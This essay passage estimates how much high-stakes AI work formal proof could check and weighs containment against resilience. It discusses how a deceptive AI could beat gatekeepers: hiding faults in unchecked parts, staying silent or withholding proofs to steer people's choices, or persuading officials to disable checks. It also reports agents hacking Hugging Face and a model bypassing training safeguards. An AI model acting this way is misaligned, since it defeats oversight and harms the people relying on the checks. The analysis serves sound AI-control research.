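Formal verification could save money. The electronic warfare report cites an estimate that a flaw costs 30 times as much to fix after production as in the design phase. If an early fix costs £1,000 and a late one £30,000, each flaw caught early saves £29,000, so a £100,000 proof pays for itself once it catches four. The report also cites studies in which formal methods lowered total development costs. But the companies that chose formal methods probably had projects that suited them, and the saving is smaller if cheap tests would have caught the same flaws. *Software is infrastructure* (2025), which argues for formal verification, says researchers still need to assess whether techniques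 that work on programs of a few lines can scale to real software.

AI is quickly reducing the effort that proof requires. In *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026), an engineer reports building a system with AI agents, from the application down to a chip design sent for manufacture, with each layer verified to a stated degree. The work took five weeks of evenings and weekends and used only consumer AI products. The engineer compares the result with verified systems such as seL4 and CompCert, which took expert teams years. This is one person's account of their own project, and the engineer had designed network hardware since 1985 and published the central theorem in 1990. It is still evidence that training and labour could soon matter less than the surveys suggest.

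Regulation so far mostly permits proof rather than requiring it. Since 2011, aviation rules have let manufacturers use formal analysis in place of some tests. The European railway software standard "highly recommends" formal methods for the most safety-critical systems, but a manufacturer can choose other approved techniques.

Customers rarely ask for proofs, but they sometimes use software that has them. Chrome and Firefox both include formally verified cryptographic routines, which billions of people use without knowing it. A proof of a shared component can therefore cover a lot of use even if very few companies write proofs.

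This evidence doesn't support the 50% in the example. Even a central estimate of 25% for software assumes that AI will make proof far more common than it is now.

### The inputs

The table gives a central percentage for each fraction, with low and high values in brackets. The values describe what might be possible within a few years. "I" marks values inferred from evidence about something similar, and "A" marks assumptions. None of the values was measured directly.

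| Work | Full specification: specified | Full specification: proved | One property: specified | One property: proved | Sent through the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software, chips and mathematics | 40 (20–50) I | 50 (20–80) I | 90 (80–95) I | 70 (40–90) I | 25 (5–75) A |
| Control and engineering | 25 (10–40) A | 40 (10–60) I | 70 (50–90) A | 60 (20–80) I | 40 (10–80) A |
| Biological and chemical designs | 0 (0–5) I | 50 (20–80) A | 80 (50–95) I | 95 (90–100) I | 60 (30–90) A |
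| Advice | 5 (0–15) A | 80 (60–90) A | 25 (10–50) A | 80 (60–90) A | 10 (0–40) A |
| Research judgment | 0 (0–5) A | 80 (60–90) A | 10 (0–30) A | 80 (60–90) A | 10 (0–40) A |

For software, the 40% and 90% are roughly the averages of the earlier ranges for nine classes of program, weighted equally. Screens and ordinary business code are much more common than cryptography, so the low value for full specifications is 20%, below the average of the nine low ends. The 50% for proof is within the range of the vericoding results. This estimate assumes that better models will roughly make up for the greater length of real systems.

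In control and engineering, a full specification covers everything the operator wants from a system, within an agreed world model. A single property, such as never overloading a line, is easier to prove because a monitor and a backup can enforce it. Regulators already require safety evidence for many of these systems, so the values in the last column are higher than for software.

For biological and chemical designs, the single property to check is that a design doesn't match a listed hazard. Machines can check this easily, and the new American policy will make many buyers use suppliers that run the check. The figures for advice and research judgment are little more than guesses. The code that researchers write counts as software.

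Each kind of work also needs a weight. The three columns give its assumed share, in per cent, of all high-stakes AI use:

| Work | Tokens | Decision value | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software, chips and mathematics | 50 | 15 | 30 |
| Control and engineering | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Biological and chemical designs | 5 | 5 | 15 |
| Advice | 25 | 50 | 20 |
| Research judgment | 15 | 20 | 20 |

Only the token weight for software has much data behind it. It is higher than the earlier three-eighths for Claude's chat products to allow for coding agents, although that usage includes plenty of low-stakes work. The expected-harm weights are the least certain, because they depend on comparing pandemics, wars and software failures that haven't happened.

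### The results

| | Tokens | Decision value | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full specification, could pass | 12% (2–25) | 6% (1–16) | 8% (1–20) |
| Full specification, would pass | 3% (0–18) | 1% (0–10) | 2% (0–14) |
| One property, could pass | 44% (20–66) | 29% (11–53) | 42% (19–65) |
| One property, would pass | 12% (2–45) | 7% (1–31) | 15% (3–46) |

For example, the first row under expected harm is the sum of 6 percentage points from software (0.3 × 0.4 × 0.5), 1.5 from control and engineering (0.15 × 0.25 × 0.4) and 0.8 from advice (0.2 × 0.05 × 0.8), or 8.3%. The low result uses the low value for every fraction and the high result uses the high value for every fraction, so the true answer is unlikely to be at either end unless the weights are badly wrong.

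On these assumptions, a machine could fully check roughly a tenth of high-stakes AI work and prove something useful about 30% to 45% of it. Proofs wouldn't necessarily remove that much of the expected harm. Biological and chemical designs account for 11 of the 42 points in the expected-harm column, and the check behind those points would miss any hazard that isn't on the list.

The calculation also uses the same fractions under every weighting, which isn't quite right. If the code that could do the most damage is also the easiest to specify, as with drug-dose limits, the expected-harm results are too low. An AI that hides faults on purpose would make them too high, because it would put the faults in the parts that nobody can check.

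### Which input matters most

The next table shows how much changing one input, while keeping the others at their central values, shifts the expected-harm results for work that *would* pass.

| Input changed | Full specification | One property |
|---|---|---|
| Part specified, from low to high | 1.0–3.4% | 10–18% |
| Part proved, from low to high | 0.8–3.4% | 10–17% |
| Part sent through the check, from low to high | 0.5–6.0% | 5–32% |
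| Weights, across the three weightings | 1.4–2.8% | 7–15% |

The share of work that users send through the check, r, matters most to the estimate and has the least evidence behind it. A government could also change r more directly than any other input, since a strictly enforced gatekeeper rule would bring it close to 100%. The results would then rise from 2% to 8% for full specifications and from 15% to 42% for single properties.

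What people accept as a check makes the largest difference to how much work *could* pass. Requiring one property instead of a full specification multiplies the expected-harm result by five.

Better provers alone would help less than one might expect. If every proof were free, the share of work that could pass against a full specification would rise from 8% to about 17%, because most of the work would still have no such specification. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about human effort. In its model, the hours that people spend on a project of size E are roughly

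H = (ν + c) × E

where ν is the part of the work that is new enough to need human decisions and c is the cost of reviewing the output. Take a project of 100 hours with ν = 0.2 and c = 0.3. People spend 50 hours on it. Perfect automatic checking removes the 30 hours of review, but people still need 20 hours to decide what they want.

### How the mix of work could change

The calculation treats the weights as fixed, but cheap verification would give people a reason to change how they work. If a proof cost a few pounds and an expert review cost thousands, a ministry might write a benefit rule as a formal specification from the start, and a factory might replace an operator's judgment with a verified controller.

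Engineers can also split a task so that a machine can check more of it. In *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026), an AI writes a program that generates the design of a wing spar, the main beam inside an aircraft's wing. A fixed checker measures the geometry and rejects any design that breaks the approved rules. People separately judge whether the spar is otherwise adequate. Catalini and colleagues expect AI to extend this process by turning things nobody used to measure into structured data.

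Suppose people replaced a quarter of high-stakes advice with software that they could fully specify, and an AI could prove half of that software correct. With expected-harm weights, this would move 5 points of weight from advice to software. The new software would add 2.5 points to the share that could pass and the lost advice would subtract 0.2, so the share would rise from 8.3% to 10.6%. Some of that gain might be false, because the share would also rise if a ministry replaced a caseworker's judgment with a rule that is easy to verify but treats people worse.

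Competition could instead push work away from formal verification. Hatfield-Dodds, in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, doubts that explicit software will outperform machine learning at what machine learning does best. He is happy to use verified software where it performs better, but expects there will be tasks where it doesn't. If a company's rival uses an unverified network for those tasks, the company may have to do the same or lose customers. The demand for speed creates similar pressure even where a proof is possible. Lahiri warns that programmers already accept AI-written code with little or no review, and people who skip reading the code are unlikely to wait for a proof unless it is nearly instant.

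Companies might also choose a cheaper substitute for proof, such as using AI to check AI. Catalini and colleagues warn that this produces false confidence when both AIs have the same blind spots. If customers can't tell "AI-reviewed" from "formally verified", companies have little reason to pay for formal verification. Catalini and colleagues want liability rules that make companies bear the cost of rare disasters, which would make proofs more valuable to those companies.

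The share can fall even while the use of proofs grows. Take the central result of 15% for work that would pass with one proven property. If the amount of checked work doubled while unchecked work grew tenfold, the share would become

30 / (30 + 850) ≈ 3.4%

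## Whether a partial share would be enough

If a machine can prove something useful about 40% of high-stakes AI work, how much the danger falls depends on what people use the proofs for. The reduction isn't necessarily 40%. One use is containment, which limits what a powerful AI can do by checking its outputs and actions before they take effect. Another is resilience, which makes software and infrastructure harder to attack, whoever the attacker is.

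A water company could put its own AI behind a gatekeeper that lets it adjust the pumps only in ways a machine has checked. Or it could have the AI write a verified replacement for the software that engineers use to log in to the pumps from home. The gatekeeper protects customers from the company's own AI, but not from a criminal who uses a different one. The new login software protects them from both, as long as the attack comes through the login. Containment therefore depends on the share of AI outputs and actions that are checked, while resilience depends on the share of vulnerable systems that are replaced.

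### The limit on containment

An AI can affect the world through many channels, such as the code it delivers, the messages it sends and the commands it runs. If checked channels carry a share c of the risk, and the checks stop a fraction e of the harm on those channels, then

risk removed = c × e

If checks are 99% effective on channels that carry 20% of the risk, they remove 19.8% of the total risk (0.2 × 0.99). Making them perfect would remove only another 0.2 percentage points, while extending them to channels that carry another 10% of the risk would remove another 9.9 points.

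Even the 19.8% reduction in risk holds only if the harm doesn't move elsewhere. That is a reasonable assumption for accidents, but an AI that fails to slip a fault into verified code can try to talk an employee into doing something harmful instead. If half of the blocked attempts succeed in some other way, the checks remove only 9.9% of the risk.

Checking what an AI delivers also does not cover what it does along the way. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills, and no check on the answers they submitted could have prevented it. In another case, which came to light in September, an OpenAI model bypassed safeguards during training and hacked an Australian government website for health statistics, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

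An agent might run 2,000 commands to write one routine. Proving the routine correct doesn't check any of those commands, and nobody could write a specification of harm for each one. But people can limit all 2,000 at once by proving that no program on the agent's computer can connect to any address outside a short list. An agent that writes sorting routines can work under that limit, but one that has to search the web and send emails needs a looser one, and somebody has to check every connection it permits.

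### An oracle that outputs one bit

People could go further and close every channel except one that a machine can check completely. A dialogue on Arbital, a wiki about AI alignment, takes this idea to an extreme. In it, Alice wants to build an oracle, an AI that only answers questions, and Bob keeps finding ways for it to do harm. Alice seals it in a chamber on the Moon with a single radio link. Bob says it could still manipulate whoever reads the answers. She limits the answers to a few bits and fixes their timing. He replies that if people ask it which of two policies is better, they have no reason to trust its answer.

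Alice's last design is the Zermelo–Fraenkel provability oracle, named after the standard axioms of mathematics. People choose a theorem in advance, and the AI may only try to prove it from those axioms. A verifier checks the proof and outputs 1 if it is valid and 0 if it isn't, after which thermite destroys the verifier.

Bob agrees that this might be safe but says it is now useless. When Alice suggests asking whether the Riemann Hypothesis is provable, he asks how that would save the world. She says the oracle could advance mathematics further than people could in two hundred years. Bob answers that AI safety researchers spend most of their time working out which theorems they want, so the oracle would advance their field by perhaps a month. If the AI could also suggest theorems, it could influence the design of future AIs, and the danger would return.

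Alice's example has since more or less come true. Checkers accepted Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in November 2026, and this hasn't obviously made AI any less dangerous.

However, Bob doesn't consider theorems about software. The water company's programmers could write the login program and ask the oracle to prove that it never admits anyone without a valid key. An output of 1 would give them a verified program containing no code from the AI. An output of 0 would be less helpful, because the program might be faulty or the AI might have failed to find a proof. A verified login might protect the water supply, though that wouldn't count as saving the world in Bob's sense.

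### Can anyone check a decisive plan?

Bob wants an AI that can do something decisive. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives the reason in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022). He expects that two years after one group can build an AI capable of destroying the world, five others will be able to as well. He argues that a safe AI therefore helps only if someone uses it for a "pivotal act", which stops everyone else from building a dangerous one. His example, which he says he doesn't advocate, is to destroy all the world's GPUs, the chips that developers use to train AI. An AI too weak for anything like this may be safe, he says, but it wouldn't stop others from building a dangerous one.

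This objection adds a third number to the containment formula. If a is the share of the total risk that comes from AIs whose developers use the checks, then

risk removed = a × c × e

If one careful company accounts for a quarter of the risk, the 19.8% falls to about 5%. Even if that company checked everything perfectly, it couldn't remove more than 25% of the total risk.

Yudkowsky also claims that people can't check an AI's plan for a pivotal act and then carry it out safely.

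1. If people could work out such a plan themselves, they could carry it out today.
2. The AI's plan must therefore depend on facts about the world that people don't know.
3. People who don't know those facts can't work out everything the plan will do.
4. So they can't tell beforehand whether it is safe.

The third step doesn't hold for every kind of output. Nobody knows how to prove the Riemann Hypothesis, but if an AI wrote a formal proof, a small program could check it. Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, replied in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* that Yudkowsky's claim is probably wrong, because verification is much easier than generation in virtually every field of research and development. But his reply is about research in general, where people mostly check each other's work by judgment and experiment. Those methods protect less well than formal proof against an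 AI that wants to deceive the people checking its work.

Yudkowsky seems to be right about a plan like destroying every GPU. The plan would act through factories, armies and governments, so a proof that it is safe would need a world model of all of them. Formal checking already fails for the sanctions memo for this reason, even though the memo involves far fewer people.

The claim that only a pivotal act, a single decisive act that saves the world, would help is more doubtful, and Christiano dislikes the concept. Bob dismisses everything else as adding one more thing to a big pool. If the claim is right, being able to check part of the work is worth almost nothing, because the pivotal act would be in the part that can't be checked. If the danger instead falls a little with each system that becomes harder to attack, many modest outputs could add up, and machines can check a good number of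 them.

### Getting a design out of the box

One reply to Yudkowsky's list proposed using oracles to produce designs. Its simpler version is for NP problems, whose solutions a computer can check quickly. People write a formal specification, the AI gives a design to a checker, and only the checker's verdict leaves the box. A commenter objected that people would learn only that a design exists, but they can get the design by asking for it one bit at a time.

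Suppose designs are three bits long and only 011, 101 and 110 meet the specification. People first ask the AI whether any acceptable design starts with 0. The AI shows 011 to the checker, which outputs "yes". They then ask whether any starts with 00, and the AI has nothing to show, so the second bit must be 1. They ask about 010, and the AI again has nothing to show, so the design is 011. This method takes one question per bit, or 8,000 questions for a one-kilobyte design.

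The AI can prove "yes" with an example but can express "no" only by staying silent. An AI that wanted people to build 101 could therefore stay silent when they asked about designs that start with 0. They would conclude that every acceptable design starts with 1, continue from there, and arrive at 101. By choosing when to stay silent, the AI could lead them to any of the three designs.

The more advanced version makes the AI prove "no" as well, through an interactive proof. In a classic illustration, a colour-blind woman has two balls that look the same to her, and a friend claims that their colours differ. She puts the balls behind her back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks the friend whether she did. The friend can always tell if the colours differ but can only guess if they match, and the chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is 1 in 2^20,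 or about one in a million. After 20 right answers she can be almost certain that the colours differ, although she still can't see any difference.

Computer scientists have proved that exchanges like this, in which the questions depend on secret random choices, can settle any problem that a computer could solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if solving it directly would take longer than the age of the universe. (In technical terms, IP equals PSPACE.) One such problem is whether any acceptable design starts with 0. Since 011 does, the AI has almost no chance of convincing the verifier otherwise and leading people to 101. They get either the first acceptable design in numerical order or no design at all, which meets Ammann's condition that the answer be unique.

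These exchanges can be long, so they don't conflict with the finding that a short exchange is unlikely to be enough for the hardest NP problems. But answering the verifier's questions may take the AI far more work than finding a design, and it isn't clear that any AI could answer them for a design of useful size.

The reply's author thought such an oracle could design software and chips, find security flaws and break codes, but didn't consider any of these decisive. Machines built from individual molecules might be decisive, if someone could specify them using the laws of physics. The specification would also have to rule out harm to people and the environment, which nobody can do even for a strand of DNA. The author accepted that the main obstacle is that people lack mathematical definitions of the problems they want solved. The oracle could therefore do only work that people can specify,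 and by the earlier estimate a machine could fully check only about a tenth of high-stakes AI work.

### An AI that withholds answers

An AI that can't pass off a false proof can still withhold a valid one, and the reply's author considers this a potentially fatal problem. Suppose the water company asks for proofs about three designs for its login software. The third meets the specification but leaks its keys through the chip's power use, which the specification doesn't mention. The AI proves the third design correct and claims to have found no proof for the other two. The company installs the third, so the AI has chosen the design, even though every proof it gave was valid.

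One proposal is to run different AIs on problems of various difficulty and replace any AI that fails on problems it should be able to solve. This works only if people can judge how hard a problem is, which is difficult when nobody has solved it. People could also decide in advance what to do after each possible response. For example, the company could commit to keeping its old software unless the AI proves the first design correct. The AI then couldn't steer the company towards the third design, but the company may miss out on a good second one. Timing is easier to handle, because the box can release every answer at a fixed time and treat a late one as a refusal.

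An older paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, considers an oracle that can output only "yes", "no" or "undetermined". Such a narrow channel would slow down attempts to manipulate people, but the oracle could still steer human development through its answers. Requiring proofs reduces this power, because the AI can then choose only which true statements people learn. The remaining power is probably tolerable if the statements are about login software, but more worrying if people spend years asking the same AI how to build its successors.

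### Replacing vulnerable software

Resilience doesn't require anyone to contain the attacker's AI. In her May 2026 call for cybersecurity proposals, Ammann argues that attackers have an advantage today only because of how people build software. An attacker looks for an input that makes a program do something its designers didn't intend. A proof that the program meets its specification can rule out such inputs. Repairing known flaws, such as the 22 that Claude Opus 4.6 found in Firefox in two weeks, may leave others undiscovered.

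But replacing some of the software may achieve less than its share suggests. Suppose an attacker can reach ten programs on a hospital's network, and each has a 10% chance of containing a flaw that would let the attacker in. If the flaws are independent, the chance that at least one program has such a flaw is

1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 65%

Replacing five of the ten programs with verified ones lowers this probability to 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41%, which removes only a little over a third of the risk. Partial replacement helps much less against an AI that can break into 90% of unverified programs. Such an AI would get in 99.999% of the time with five unverified programs left, and 90% of the time with only one left.

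The hospital can do better by choosing carefully what to replace. If everything from outside has to pass through a single firewall, verifying that firewall could protect all ten programs from most outsiders. Dalrymple chose this example in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview about ARIA's programme. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control used to have dedicated wires between their sites, and many of these connections now run over the internet. He wanted to secure them with a formally verified firewall. (It wouldn't stop an attacker who had already taken over a machine on the inside.)

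Shared components offer a similar advantage. The Straits Times reported that on 22 October 2026, governments and companies around the world shut down websites because AI models had found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language. Verified software for running PHP could protect all of those sites from such flaws at once. However, PHP is a large language that grew without a formal definition, so specifying it might be as frustrating as specifying PDF.

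Proofs about software also leave out many kinds of attack. Ammann excludes deceptive emails, badly configured systems, tampering by suppliers and leaks through a chip's physical behaviour. She estimates that attacks that don't rely on deceiving people or compromising suppliers account for 30–40% of the total cost. If that share were spread evenly across the vulnerable systems, replacing half of them would prevent at most 15–20% of the total cost, and attackers would probably put more effort into deception.

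Ammann values a robust solution at a trillion pounds a year or more. This figure relies on a European Commission estimate of the cost of cybercrime in 2020, which would reach £10 trillion by 2025 if it kept doubling every five years. That is more than a tenth of the world's output, so a solution is probably worth less than Ammann estimates, though even £100 billion a year would be a lot of money.

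None of these savings will happen until people install the new software. *DARPA convenes colloquium to advance rigorous cybersecurity techniques* (Daigle, 2025) reports that DARPA's deputy director, Rob McHenry, told an audience in June 2025 that "today is the last day of the cyber-vulnerability era". The PHP flaws came to light sixteen months after his speech. DARPA considers its tools ready for widespread use and has offered defence companies seed money to try them, which suggests that many still need persuading.

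### What stability would buy

Ammann also argues that governments and companies will be better able to manage the arrival of more powerful AI if neither criminals nor escaped AIs can shut down power and water. She intends guaranteed safe AI for systems that could help people cause large-scale damage, or spread like malware, but couldn't discover and exploit new laws of physics just by thinking and simulating. She doesn't claim it would work for more capable systems. Resilience would therefore mainly give people time, and its value depends on whether they use that time to learn how to control stronger systems.

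Hatfield-Dodds thinks better software security would be great but says it isn't really an AI safety agenda, though he later added that it could be part of one. Another participant in the discussion took it more seriously because of the risk of theft. Suppose a careful company builds an AI it can trust and plans to use it to slow down the race. The plan fails if a hostile state steals a copy and uses it for something else, and the participant thought no leading AI company was close to being able to stop a determined state from stealing one. Theft is a convincing example because it also undermines containment, as a thief won't run the stolen AI behind the company's gatekeeper. The possible targets in Ammann's call include the software that runs AI models.

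Verified systems might also help rivals agree on limits. Ammann suggests proving that a computing cluster hasn't used more than an agreed amount of computation to train a model. With a suitable kind of proof, the other side could check this without learning anything else about the model. Such an agreement would raise the share of the risk that comes from developers who accept the checks (*a* in the containment formula). The agreement would still require trustworthy hardware measurements and a way to find undeclared clusters.

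Several partial defences can be worth having together even when none is enough alone. If containment removes 19.8% of the risk and other measures independently stop 30% of what remains, the risk falls to

0.802 × 0.7 ≈ 56%

of its original level. But defences often share a weakness. An AI that persuades an official to switch off the gatekeeper might persuade the same official to open the firewall.

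### ARIA's change of programme

ARIA has already had to choose between containment and resilience. Its original plan, from early 2024, was to show that AI could earn money in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through gatekeepers. The programme has a budget of £59 million and runs until the end of 2027.

In November 2025 the agency cancelled the machine-learning part, shortly before applications closed. It had planned to give £18 million to a non-profit to develop the AI skills needed for the gatekeeper. Dalrymple told ARIA that he would probably have chosen nobody, because he now expected ordinary frontier models to acquire many of those skills soon anyway.

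ARIA then dropped the planned second round of applications in physical systems such as energy networks, though projects from the first round could finish. The agency explains on the website of Ammann's programme that AI had advanced faster than it had projected. The plan had allowed for the possibility that dangerous general-purpose AI would not become openly available, which ARIA concluded was no longer realistic. A gatekeeper is much less useful if anyone can get an equally powerful AI without one.

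In the new plan, which followed in May 2026, Ammann writes that timely international consensus on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme will concentrate on resilience, starting with cybersecurity. The £18 million now pays for tools for modelling and proof. Dalrymple appears to share Ammann's doubts about international consensus. A description of his July interview with The Cognitive Revolution says he no longer considers global coordination on safe AI use plausible, but still sees verified artifacts as essential.

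These decisions don't show that formal checking failed. ARIA cancelled the machine-learning work because AI was getting better at the necessary skills without ARIA's help, which is encouraging for proof. It moved away from gatekeepers mainly because too few developers seemed likely to use them, which would keep *a* low however good the checks became. The change does make it less likely that the verified grid controller, which might have settled the argument between Ammann and Hatfield-Dodds, will appear soon, although energy remains on the list of later applications.

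The cybersecurity work should produce evidence about how well proofs hold up against attack. Ammann has £20 million for three to six teams that will build verified components and a separate team that will try to break them. They will work in eight-week cycles, with six weeks to build and prove a component, one to attack it and one to review the results. The attackers can watch the whole process. Ammann wants them to look for gaps in the specifications, the models of the attacker and the parts that everyone trusts.

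If most successful attacks exploit something missing from a specification, better provers won't help much, and the teams will need to spend more of their six weeks deciding what to prove. An attacker with a year may still break a component that survives its week of attacks. Innovate UK Business Connect's notice about the call, *ARIA*, gave 31 October 2026 as the next deadline for new teams, and projects can run until the end of November 2027.
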